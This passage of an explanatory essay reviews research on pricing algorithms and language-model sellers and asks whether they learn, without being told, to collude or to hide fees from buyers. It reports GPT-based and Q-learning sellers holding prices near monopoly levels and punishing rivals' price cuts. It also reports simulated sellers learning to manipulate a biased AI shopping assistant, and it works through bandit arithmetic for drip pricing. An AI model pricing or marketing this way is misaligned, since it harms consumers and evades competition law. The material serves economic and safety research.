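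*Learning from Seller Experiments in Online Markets* (Einav, Kuchler and colleagues, 2011) examined shipping charges on a much larger scale. Professional eBay sellers often list the same item many times on different terms. The researchers found 6,655 cases in which a seller had varied the shipping charge, covering 117,202 listings. Each extra dollar of shipping lowered the winning bid by only 70 to 80 cents, so the buyer paid 20 to 30 cents more in total.

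Free shipping separately raised the average price by about $3, though some of that increase may have come from eBay placing those listings higher in its search results. A seller who replaces free shipping with a $5 charge loses the $3 and gets back at most $1.50, or 30 cents on the dollar. Even at that rate, the charge has to reach $10 before the seller breaks even, and Einav and colleagues conclude that charges below roughly that level were a mistake.

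What an algorithm learned from these buyers would therefore depend on how it searched. If it started with free shipping and tried adding a dollar or two, revenue would fall and it would return to free shipping. It would find the profitable high charges only if it tried a much larger increase. A high charge also wouldn't prove that the algorithm was exploiting inattentive buyers. Until shortly before the study, eBay took no commission on shipping, so sellers could pay less commission by moving part of the item's price into the shipping charge.

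### Human sellers in competition

Laboratory experiments can compare the same market with and without a way for sellers to obscure their prices, a comparison missing from the StubHub and eBay evidence. In *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, Fehr and Wu (2025) set up markets in which six people sold to human buyers over 20 periods, with real money at stake. Each seller posted a headline price for a basic product and could add features, each with its own value and price. Buyers saw those details only if they spent time opening them, and that time cost them money.

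In a comparison condition, sellers could not obscure anything, and buyers saw the overall value of every product, net of its price. Competition pushed prices down to the cost of production within a few periods, and almost everyone bought the best product available.

In another condition, the features were worth more to buyers than they cost to provide, like an extended warranty or the right to cancel a booking. Products became complicated and stayed that way, and sellers kept about a third of the total gains from trade after prices had settled. Buyers didn't search enough to prevent this. In about 40 percent of cases, they looked at one product or none. In about 40 percent, they saw fewer than 60 percent of the features of the products they looked at.

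The sellers expected buyers to open only about three of a product's six features, and they tended to put the worst ones at the bottom of the list. Most of their profit came from overpriced features. The order of the list raised their profit only because buyers stopped reading. When Fehr and Wu made searching more expensive, buyers searched less and sellers raised the prices of the features further.

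When the features added no value and only split the price into more parts, half of the markets stayed complicated, and buyers lost about as much as they did when the features were useful. In the other half, buyers noticed that complicated products were usually worse and avoided them. Products in these markets became simpler over time, and buyers ended up with nearly all the gains. When features are useful, buyers can't treat complexity as a sign of a worse product, because a product with more features usually is better. An experimenter who gave software sellers only useless features to add might therefore conclude too quickly that competition eliminates obfuscation.

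The number of competitors also matters, but the evidence conflicts on how. In *Shrouding add-on information*, an experiment by Normann and Wenzel (2019), firms sold a basic product with an add-on and could hide the add-on's price. As in the hotel example, hiding and disclosing were both stable outcomes. Prices often ended up hidden in markets with two firms, but not in markets with four.

Playing repeatedly against the same rival helped pairs of firms keep the price of the basic product above the competitive level, but it did not make hiding the add-on price more common. The threat of disclosure helped sustain the higher basic price, because a firm that was undercut could respond by disclosing the add-on price, which would reduce profits for both.

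Real hotels show the opposite pattern. Chiles (2017), in *Shrouded Information and Strategic Transparency*, studied resort fees, which are compulsory charges that some American hotels add to the room rate. A hotel was one to two percentage points more likely to charge such a fee when its market had ten more competing hotels. Chiles also cites a laboratory study by Kalaycı in which prices were equally complicated with two, three and five sellers.

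The difference may arise because a single honest seller has more effect in a small market. In a small laboratory market, at least one firm is more likely to be honest when there are four firms than when there are two, while one honest hotel among dozens may go unnoticed. Places with many hotels may also attract more tourists who never come back.

Chiles also found that hotels were more likely to charge a resort fee if their competitors did. Hotels in the same city might all charge one for some local reason, so Chiles isolated the effect of competitors by using how often hotel chains charged the fee in other cities. How often Hilton charges resort fees elsewhere helps predict whether its Los Angeles hotel does, but it shouldn't affect a Best Western in Los Angeles except through Hilton's behaviour there. A seller that learns among competitors who already hide their fees may be rewarded for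 doing the same.

### What a hidden fee costs later

If showing fees late makes some customers leave for good, a test that lasts a couple of weeks will overstate the gain. StubHub's data show no sign of this. Buyers shown fees late were 3.3 percent less likely to abandon the site over the following 12 months than buyers shown all-in prices. The two groups aren't directly comparable, though, because showing fees late changed who bought. Blake and colleagues therefore also looked at people who had logged in before the test, whether or not they then bought anything, and found no significant difference in how many returned.

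Experience gave customers only limited protection. Among people with at least ten recorded visits to the site, showing fees late still raised spending by 15 percent. After the whole site switched to showing fees late, buyers who had already seen this during the test spent about as much as those seeing it for the first time. Customers who disliked the practice may also have had no better alternative, because Ticketmaster and other ticket sites showed their fees late too.

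Hiding fees does hurt hotels' reputations. In *Shrouded Prices and Firm Reputation*, Chiles used differences in how booking channels disclosed resort fees, which helps to separate the effect of hiding a fee from the effect of charging one. Hidden fees lowered travellers' ratings by about 0.15 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Hotels that could expect a harsher punishment were much less likely to adopt hidden fees, so the hotels that did adopt them probably had less to lose.

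For comparison, Luca and Reshef (2021), in *The Effect of Price on Firm Reputation*, found that a 1 percent increase in menu prices lowered a business's average rating by 3 to 5 percent on a large rating and ordering platform. For a hotel rated 4.0, a loss of 0.15 points is just under 4 percent. If hotel guests react as diners do, hiding a resort fee lowers a hotel's rating about as much as raising its prices by 1 percent.

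Legal action can take much longer. In August 2024, almost nine years after StubHub's switch, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued the company over hidden fees and other allegedly deceptive design, according to the website Deceptive Design.

The rental site earned $2.30 per visitor from the page that showed fees late and $2.00 from the all-in page, so showing fees late stays more profitable unless bad reviews drive away more than about 13 percent of the site's visitors. The A/B test could not detect even a loss that large, because guests shown either page read the same reviews. Bad reviews would reduce traffic to both pages and leave the difference in earnings per visitor unchanged.

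## What harmful pricing have algorithms learned without being told to?

StubHub's experiment showed that hiding a fee can be profitable, but people designed both pages and decided to compare them. The best evidence that software can learn a harmful practice by itself concerns price collusion, in which sellers together hold prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting one another. Buyers overpay whether managers agreed on the prices or each seller's software learned to keep them high, though competition law generally targets only the agreement. Because collusion needs at least two sellers and hiding a fee needs only one, evidence of learned collusion doesn't directly show that software would learn to hide fees.

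### Two sellers that learned to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learning sellers in a simulated market. Each sells a product that costs 1 to make, and buyers choose one of the products or neither. The products differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses some customers but not all. If each seller maximized only its current profit, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 for each.

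In each period, both sellers choose from 15 prices that run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each seller bases its choice only on the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps an estimate of the value of each price in each situation, 3,375 in all, and revises one estimate after every period using the standard Q-learning update with a discount factor of 0.95. The sellers experiment less over time. They can't communicate, they have no information about demand, and each one's reward is its own profit.

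To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain measures how far sellers' profits rise from the competitive level (0 percent) toward the monopoly level (100 percent). Each seller in this market makes about 0.223 per potential customer at competitive prices and 0.337 at monopoly prices, so a seller that makes 0.320 has a gain of 85 percent. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, and the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across all of them. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

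High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the sellers might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both sellers return to their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

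The update rule explains how a table can contain such a threat. At 1.78, each seller earns about 0.323 per period, which is worth 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46 if it continues forever. Undercutting to 1.58 earns about 0.355 once. But if the price war that follows reduces the value of the next situation to 6.2, undercutting is worth 0.355 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.245. A seller that has tried both prices often enough will have a higher estimate for 1.78.

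The high prices also disappeared when threats could not work. When the sellers put little weight on the future, the gain fell to 16 percent, close to the 12 percent that the coarse list of prices can produce on its own. Sellers with no memory of past prices also stayed near the competitive level.

The sellers chose from 15 prices supplied by the programmers, but they worked out for themselves the rule of answering a price cut with a short price war and then returning to the high price. The rental site's software did less, since it only chose between two finished pages.

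### Slow learning and the choice of algorithm

At typical settings, the sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which would be eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Profits started to rise much earlier, and a company could train its software in a simulation first. However, each seller learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

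*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) weakens the objection that learning is too slow. It starts with trained policies and examines which ones rational firms would choose for a short contest, testing Q-learning, a bandit algorithm and language models. When the firms have equal costs, each type has at least one equilibrium that leads to collusion. Collusion can therefore be a stable choice over a short period, though firms would not necessarily reach it.

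Faster learning doesn't always preserve the high prices, though. A Q-learner can revise its estimates for all prices in each period, including those it didn't charge. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), this greatly speeds up learning but usually leads to competitive prices. The paper shows that an algorithm can learn faster without built-in economic knowledge.

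Collusion also depends on how much the sellers experiment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learners that kept experimenting enough did not collude. It adds that there is little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Some other learning algorithms guarantee that, in hindsight, the seller could not have earned more by systematically replacing one of its prices with another. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that such algorithms don't collude under a reasonable definition of collusion.

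Prices also depend on how designers choose the algorithms' settings. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) gave each of two designers 1,000 possible settings for a Q-learner and simulated all one million pairs. When each designer chose the best response to the other's settings, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Strong collusion required the designers to choose their settings jointly, which Carissimo and colleagues regard as explicit collusion between people.

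That conclusion seems to conflict with *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, but the two studies evaluate algorithms at different stages. Carissimo and colleagues count profits from the first round, so all of the algorithm's early mistakes reduce the designer's total. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, firms choose among policies that have already been trained. Whether competing firms would choose software that colludes may therefore depend on how much of the learning happens before the software enters the market.

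### High prices without a threat

Q-learners can also get stuck at high prices without learning to punish anyone. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen when all the estimates in the table start at zero. If two sellers happen to charge a high price throughout the experimental phase, both make a profit, so their estimates for that price rise above zero. Their estimates for lower prices, which they never tried, stay at zero. Once experimentation ends, each seller keeps charging the price with the highest estimate, so neither learns that undercutting the other would earn more.

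Chica and colleagues calculate a minimum probability for this outcome. The same process can lock in the competitive price, so the result depends on which prices the sellers happen to try. More experimentation would help buyers in the first case, but it might not break up a cartel that has learned to punish price cuts.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested the effect of having the same sellers meet repeatedly. Each Q-learner faced one rival throughout in some runs, while in others the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the pairs. Keeping the same rival raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 27 percentage points (95 percent interval 20 to 35).

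In half of the runs, prices rose even though the sellers could not see their rival's prices and so could not respond to a price cut. By the end of training, keeping the same partner raised the profit gain by 52 points in these runs, but the effect had faded to roughly zero in the runs where sellers could see them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

They propose that the two sellers' estimates rise together. When one seller tries a high price, the other immediately earns more, whatever it is charging, and raises its estimate for its current price. Only about half of the predictions Arslan and colleagues derived from this explanation came out in the right direction. Whatever the cause, an investigator who looked only for punishment would have missed these high prices.

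### Language models with a profit goal

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn harmful pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) ran two GPT-4 sellers for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In every period, each model saw up to 100 past periods of prices and its own sales and profits, read its notes from the previous period, and set a new price. The prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion, punishment or price wars.

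Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines, with 21 runs each. In the first, they told the model to explore different strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

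The reminder about undercutting gave the model no new information, since models with the first prompt consistently answered, when asked, that lower prices increase sales. The wording seems instead to have changed what they focused on. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to early periods and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. The sentences about avoiding price wars raised the average price by 0.039, and those about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

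These effects are hard to predict from the text of a prompt. When Fish and colleagues added to the second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed, and the models wrote about price wars more often. In theory, the addition should have made collusion harder, because sellers who care less about the future are less deterred by the threat of a later price war.

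No one told the language models to price this way, but they may have been reproducing something from their training data. Fish and colleagues point out that this data may have included academic papers and court cases about collusion. Calvano's Q-learners, by contrast, started with no information about markets.

Newer models can behave the same way. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) then examined whether such models punish price cuts. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's next prices in the two versions. The comparison has to allow for ordinary competition, since a seller that maximizes only today's profit will also respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price,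 though by less.

Of nine prompted models, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, while a seller maximising its current profit would have matched about 37 percent of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. These sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling at the end of two of them.

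Most of the other models followed crude rules. Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, which should make no difference to a seller that understands its market, but most of the open models moved to a different point on the scale between competitive and monopoly prices. Many also wrote about price wars they never started. A high price from a language model can therefore be a strategy or a misreading of the market, and the model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which.

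### What training adds

Tran and Yu also trained small language models, mostly the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, using their profits as the training signal. Before training, the Qwen3 model priced far above the monopoly level and earned very little. It then learned different pricing habits depending on which rival it trained against.

When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus half a unit, almost exactly the competitive price, whatever its rival did. When it trained against a program that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high, because the program matched every cut one period later. Two copies of the model trained against the program then charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither responded when the other cut its price, so either could have earned more by undercutting the other.

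The third rival usually charged the monopoly price but often undercut the model, and nothing short of a costly price war would stop the undercutting, even temporarily. The model learned to match its cuts. When two copies of this model competed, they too charged twice their cost and earned nearly the same high profits. In four of nine training runs, the copies also punished a 10 percent cut enough to make it unprofitable, although small cuts were still profitable. The copies had learned only to cope with a cheating rival, and nobody had trained them to sustain a cartel.

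None of the models learned to start the price war, even though it would have earned more than matching. They had hardly ever tried it, choosing it in only 5 to 23 of about 40,000 responses in each of the nine runs. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen it, the model learned to start one every time. Q-learners, which start by trying every price, found the price war without help in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

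Training on profit thus reinforced strategies the language model already tended to try, but did not make it explore every strategy that might be profitable. Larger models or longer training could produce different results, since Tran and Yu trained models of at most 4 billion parameters.

### When the sellers differ

Competing companies rarely use identical software with identical instructions. In one test, Fish and colleagues gave one seller the first prompt and the other the second. Both sellers still charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A company therefore has some incentive to choose the prompt that mentions undercutting, which would lower prices if its rival did the same.

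*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model sellers that differ in patience and in access to market data. The researchers set each seller's patience by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. Unequal access to data makes collusion harder to sustain, because a seller that can't reliably detect a price cut can't credibly threaten to punish it. This argument applies only where threats keep prices high, and Arslan's Q-learners reached high prices without seeing their rivals' prices.

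Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent harmful pricing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in four-seller markets. Taken together, the mixed markets did not differ significantly from those in which all four sellers used the same model. The models had very different tendencies, however, and they behaved as economists' theory of price leadership predicts, with one firm setting a price that others follow, even though nobody had told them which should lead.

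### When coordination lowers prices

Software that learns to coordinate can also leave buyers better off. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulates Q-learning sellers on a site like Amazon. Each seller chooses a price and bids for the sponsored position at the top of the search results. Some buyers look only at the first few products because searching takes effort.

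When many buyers search this little, the top position is valuable. Competing sellers bid a lot for it and pass the cost on to buyers, so even the competitive price is high. The Q-learners learned to bid less, which lowered their costs. When search costs were high enough, this saving outweighed their incentive to raise prices together, and prices ended up below the competitive level. The sellers still earned more because they spent less on advertising and more people bought.

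Zhao and Berman also analyzed Amazon data from more than 2,000 search terms. Prices were lower where buyers' search costs and the use of pricing algorithms were both high, as the simulation predicts. But they had to infer from price patterns which sellers used algorithms, and sellers had not adopted the software at random. The simulation therefore supports the mechanism more strongly than the Amazon data support its effect on real prices.

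### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied in 2024. Bichler and colleagues report that margins rose by 28 percent in local markets with two stations when both adopted pricing software. In places with only one station, adopting the software did not change prices. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without a local competitor should have raised their prices too.

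Other evidence supports this. Zhao and Berman cite research by Calder-Wang and Kim that linked pricing algorithms to higher rents and lower occupancy in American apartment buildings. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Firms that adopt AI pricing may differ from others in ways that also affect their markups, so the comparison between petrol stations with and without a rival is more informative.

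Pricing software can also carry out a conspiracy that people have already formed. Bichler and colleagues mention poster sellers in Britain who used simple algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon as part of a cartel. The German stations are a better candidate for uninstructed collusion, but companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works. We can't tell from higher margins alone whether the stations' software learned to punish price cuts, got stuck at high prices or followed rules a programmer had written.

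## Would a simple pricing algorithm learn to hide fees by trial and error?

When two sellers learn to collude, each price change by one alters what the other's prices will earn, so an estimate that was right last week may be wrong today. A seller can hide a fee alone. If its visitors respond as StubHub's did, showing the fee late earns more from the first day, and the next thousand visitors will behave much like the last thousand. In a steady setting like this, Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to find the most profitable option eventually, provided it keeps trying every option and makes smaller and smaller adjustments. No such general guarantee covers several sellers learning at the same time.

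Collusion also depends on circumstances that don't matter to a lone seller. In exploratory runs by Arslan and colleagues, prices rose more with one permanent rival than with about three. The choice of algorithm matters too. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) paired learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller wins every sale. Most standard learners ended up close to competitive prices, including Exp3, a bandit algorithm that learns only from its own profit. The clearest exception was UCB, a bandit algorithm that always picks the option with the highest plausible profit given its results so far. Two UCB sellers stayed near the highest price allowed. But UCB was designed for a single decision-maker in a steady setting, where it reliably finds the best option. The choice of algorithm should therefore matter much less for whether software learns to hide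 a fee than for whether it learns to collude.

If software can learn from a profit signal to start and end a price war, it should also be able to learn to hide a fee when doing so raises profit immediately. But hiding the fee must be one of its available actions, and it must remain profitable after customers and competitors react.

### A bandit with two pages

The following figures are illustrative. A seller's software can show an all-in price of $100, or a first price of $80 with a compulsory $20 fee added at checkout. The seller earns $20 on each sale either way. Of the visitors who see the all-in price, 5.0 percent buy, compared with 5.7 percent of those who see the fee late, which is the same 14 percent increase that StubHub measured. Profit per visitor is

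all-in: 0.050 × $20 = $1.00

late fee: 0.057 × $20 = $1.14

To detect this difference with an 80 percent chance, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an ordinary A/B test needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.050 × 0.950 + 0.057 × 0.943) / 0.007² ≈ 16,200

visitors to each page. A standard correction for counting whole sales raises this to roughly 16,500. At that point the seller would expect 825 sales from the all-in page and about 940 from the other. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would finish the test in 33 days.

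A bandit starts shifting visitors before the result is statistically significant, which saves money but makes the outcome depend partly on luck. If it stopped experimenting after 1,000 visitors to each page, it would settle on the all-in page about 23 percent of the time because that page happened to be ahead, and its records would not show the mistake. Rawat warns that reinforcement-learning methods in general can settle on an inferior policy without any sign of it. After 16,500 visitors to each page, the all-in page has less than a 0.3 percent chance of being ahead. If the bandit keeps choosing a page at random for one visitor in ten, it ends up showing the late fee to about 95 percent of visitors.

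### What the software has to control

An algorithm that controls only the total price can't hide part of it, however long it trains. Suppose instead that it sets the advertised price and the fee separately, and that the website's checkout always adds fees on the last page. Moving $20 from the advertised price to the fee then turns all-in pricing into drip pricing. The designer doesn't need to supply an explicit option to hide fees, and may have thought of both settings as ordinary pricing controls.

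Software that changes the fee in small steps may still miss a large fee that would be profitable, as with shipping charges on eBay. Testing more options also requires more data. Testing 120 page designs with 16,500 visitors each would take almost two million visitors. A bandit needs fewer because it drops poor designs early, but a small shop, unlike a large platform, might never make enough sales to find the best one. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, warns that dark patterns can cause widespread harm when firms continuously refine them through A/B testing and show them to many consumers at low cost. The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) considers the possibility that machine learning will run these tests itself, and notes that developers may not foresee all the harm that complex systems cause.

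Software that can tell visitors apart may profit from revealing a fee late, even if doing so to everyone wouldn't raise profit. Suppose a late fee raises purchases from 5 to 6 percent among the half of visitors who overlook it, but annoys the other half and lowers their purchases from 5 to 4 percent. The late-fee page then sells no more overall than the all-in page, so an ordinary bandit gains nothing by showing it. A contextual bandit, which also observes something about each visitor, such as their device or past purchases, can learn to show the late fee only to the first half. Sales then rise to 5.5 percent and profit to $1.10 per visitor. The CMA considers it feasible for firms to personalise drip pricing in this way.

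### When the cost comes later

So far the example has ignored what happens after the sale. Let L be the later cost of each late-fee sale compared with an all-in sale, including refunds, complaints and lost repeat business. The all-in page earns more if

0.057 × ($20 − L) < $1.00

which requires L to be more than about $2.46, or 12 percent of the margin. One way to reach that figure is for the late fee to reduce by 12 percentage points the chance that a buyer returns for one more purchase.

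The threshold for L is higher if customers usually come back, because showing the fee late also brings in more customers who might return. If an ordinary customer is worth another $10 in later purchases, L has to exceed about $3.68. StubHub found no sign that showing fees late drove customers away over the following year, so for some sellers L may be well below either threshold.

A large L has no effect on software that doesn't record it. Most testing systems use an attribution window, a fixed period after a visit during which the software credits later events to the page the visitor saw. With the simpler threshold of $2.46, suppose L is $4, of which $1 comes from refunds in the first week and $3 from lost business spread evenly over the following year. The late-fee page actually earns 0.057 × $16 = $0.91 per visitor, less than the honest page. But with a seven-day window, the software counts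 only the refunds and records 0.057 × $19 = $1.08, so it chooses the late fee. It would need a window of about six months to choose the honest page.

A Q-learner can count later losses without a fixed window, but it discounts them. If the whole $4 loss comes after six months and the software multiplies future profit by 0.95 for each month's delay, the loss counts as $2.94 and the all-in page scores higher. With a factor of 0.90, the loss counts as $2.13 and the late fee scores higher.

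The discount factor applies to each period, so its effect depends on how often the software updates. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95. In software that updates daily, that factor shrinks a loss 30 days away to 21 percent of its value, so L would have to exceed $11 to change the decision. A designer could cause this heavy discounting just by copying a standard setting.

Even a long attribution window doesn't capture the sales lost to bad reviews, because the reviews lower sales on both pages. To measure that loss, the seller would have to switch the whole site between all-in prices and fees shown late in the purchase, keeping each for a long stretch.

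The stretches would have to be long because disclosing fees may take time to become profitable. *The Hidden Cost of Hidden Fees*, a simulation of online platforms, suggests that results can get worse before they improve when a platform builds trust by disclosing its fees. An algorithm that tried all-in prices for a week would record only the decline.

A pricing algorithm can learn from delayed effects if its designer plans for them. *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (2017) describes an algorithm for customers who judge today's price against the prices they remember. The algorithm includes the price history in its model of demand, so it can learn that a price affects later sales as well as current ones. But this doesn't ensure honest pricing because, as the paper points out, a seller can also learn to influence customers by choosing the order of its prices. An algorithm that modeled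 the delayed effects of fees in the same way might use all-in prices to build up a good rating, then switch to fees disclosed late in the purchase while the rating lasts.

### Adding a second seller

A seller's algorithm can keep hiding a fee even after competition removes the extra profit from doing so. Suppose a rival starts showing its fees late too. The first seller's late-fee page now converts 5.0 percent of visitors again and earns $1.00 per visitor, the same as the seller made originally. Its all-in page, which looks $20 more expensive than anything the rival advertises, converts only 4.4 percent. The bandit keeps showing the fee late because the all-in page earns only $0.88 per visitor.

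The theory of hidden prices also leads us to expect that two Q-learners will both hide a compulsory fee, as long as some buyers are naive and no seller's advertising can reach all of them. Neither seller has to remember what the other did or threaten to punish it. Sellers without memory should therefore still learn to hide fees, even though Calvano's sellers stayed near competitive prices when they had no memory.

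Sellers that can coordinate might even learn to be honest. Suppose late fees mostly take customers from the rival and also cause complaints, so that profit per visitor is as follows (the figures are again invented):

| This seller | Rival shows all-in price | Rival shows fee late |
|---|---|---|
| All-in price | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| Late fee | $1.14 | $0.95 |

Whatever its rival does, a seller earns more in the current period by using the late fee, so two impatient sellers both use it and earn $0.95 each. If both showed all-in prices, they would each earn $1.00. A patient seller could protect that outcome by answering a late fee with late fees of its own. The other seller would then gain $0.14 once by switching to the late fee but lose $0.05 in every later period, which isn't worthwhile if its discount factor is above about 0.74.

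The ability to punish raises prices in Calvano's market, but here it would keep the fee visible. Something similar happened when Zhao and Berman let Q-learners set advertising bids as well as prices, and the sellers learned to save money by bidding less. But sellers that coordinate on all-in prices might also coordinate on a higher total. And where hidden fees raise both sellers' profits, for example because the visible price can't fall further, hiding them is more profitable whether the sellers compete or coordinate.

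The outcome is harder to predict for avoidable fees because hiding and honesty can both be stable. In the earlier hotel example, an honest hotel earned $5 per guest from parking. A hotel that hid its fee earned $12 if all its rivals did the same, but only $3 if a rival's advertising had educated most of the guests. Suppose two Q-learning hotels with equal room prices begin by choosing at random between hiding and advertising the fee. Hiding then earns an average of (12 + 3)/2 = $7.50, more than the honest $5, so both hotels' estimates start to favor hiding. Honesty would earn more only if the rival advertised its fee more than 78 percent of the time.

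Adding sellers can reverse this. With four hotels choosing at random, all three of a hotel's rivals hide their fees only one time in eight. If advertising by one hotel educates as many guests as advertising by several, a hotel that hides its fee averages 1/8 × $12 + 7/8 × $3 = $4.13, and showing the fee now pays better from the start. Normann and Wenzel found the same pattern among human sellers, who commonly hid prices in markets of two firms but not in markets of four. Q-learners might not follow it, since early luck, starting estimates and the rate of experimentation also affect which strategy they settle on. Chica and colleagues limit experimentation in their model because it costs firms money, and sellers that stop experimenting early can get stuck either hiding or showing their fees.

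### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a bandit or Q-learning seller learns to disclose a fee late instead of quoting an all-in price, or to use complicated terms instead of simple ones. The closest is a simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), in which sellers learn to manipulate an AI shopping assistant.

Six Q-learning sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices. Each chooses how much to pay for prominence and how manipulative to make its product description, on a four-step scale from honest text to a mix of keywords, anchoring and framing. The platform that ranks the products also uses Q-learning. The shopping assistant is a formula whose biases are based on measurements of real language models. It scores products higher if they are near the top of the page or have manipulative descriptions.

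Consumer surplus rose by 9.6 percent, compared with a market without manipulation, when the sellers learned but the platform ranked products by quality. When the platform learned too, consumer surplus fell by 37.1 percent, and buyers were worse off in all 100 runs. Affonso argues that this harm requires no threats or agreement, because the platform and the sellers each profit from exploiting the assistant whatever the other does. The harm typically appeared within 3,500 rounds, far fewer than Calvano's sellers needed to settle.

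Two more results support the argument that exploiting buyers is easier to learn than colluding. The harm persisted when the sellers and the platform used Exp3, the bandit algorithm that reached nearly competitive prices in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. When Affonso removed the assistant's biases, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

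It is harder to explain why buyers benefited when only the sellers learned. A likely reason is that the formula gives manipulation more weight near the top of the page. The most aggressive description adds 1.5 points to the first product's score but only about 0.8 to a product in the middle, so when the platform ranks by quality and every seller manipulates, the best product gains most. Affonso suggests instead that manipulation is a sign of quality, because sellers of better products earn more per sale and can afford more of it. That seems less likely, since manipulation costs nothing in the simulation.

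Because manipulation is free and the formula rewards it, the sellers were almost certain to profit from it. The simulation shows that simple learners can pick a profitable manipulation from a list, and that its effect on buyers depends on how the platform ranks products. The simulation doesn't include hidden fees, and it can't show whether real buyers would make them profitable.

A different simulation shows how software might drop a fee. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car-rental market in which language models play the customers, their assistants and six sellers. Cars rent for about $70 a day but cost $80 to supply, and sellers make up the difference with a refuelling charge and a pre-ticked add-on. Each seller has a pricing tool that calculates the best rate and fees from the share of its own customers who have been paying the fees.

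After half the customers received assistants that could cancel the add-on, sellers that set their own fees charged none in 19 percent of cases. When Huang and Xiao had the pricing tool set the fees instead, that share rose to 89 percent. The tool stopped recommending fees because too few customers were paying them, not because it favored honesty.

Those customers were unusually careful, since the model that played them read the small print on more than 80 percent of days. The tool also calculated its recommendations from a demand estimate the researchers supplied, so it didn't learn by trial and error. And customers could avoid both charges, whereas a compulsory fee would keep earning money from every customer who completed the purchase.

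### The missing experiment

Simulated buyers would be enough to check that the software hides an avoidable fee only when theory predicts that doing so is profitable. Real buyers would make the test more informative. Ning has already measured how AI buyers respond when two sellers each choose one of three markups and one of three ways of wording the fees, which gives each seller's profit in all 81 combinations. The sellers in that study don't learn, but a researcher could use those profits to train two competing Q-learners and see whether they settle on the complicated wording. A laboratory version could replace the sellers in Normann and Wenzel's experiment with algorithms and recruit people as buyers.

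Each seller should choose its total price and how to display it separately. The researcher could then vary the number of sellers and start some runs with every seller showing all-in prices and others with every seller hiding fees, to test whether both practices are stable. Forcing one trained seller to show its full price for a while would show whether its rival responds or keeps hiding the fee simply because that is profitable.

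To test the delayed cost separately, the researcher could run the two-page example with L set at $1 or $4 and give the software either a one-week or a one-year attribution window. A bandit that maximises recorded profit should choose to show the fee late in every case except a $4 loss with a one-year window.

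## Does training a language model on sales results make its marketing deceptive?

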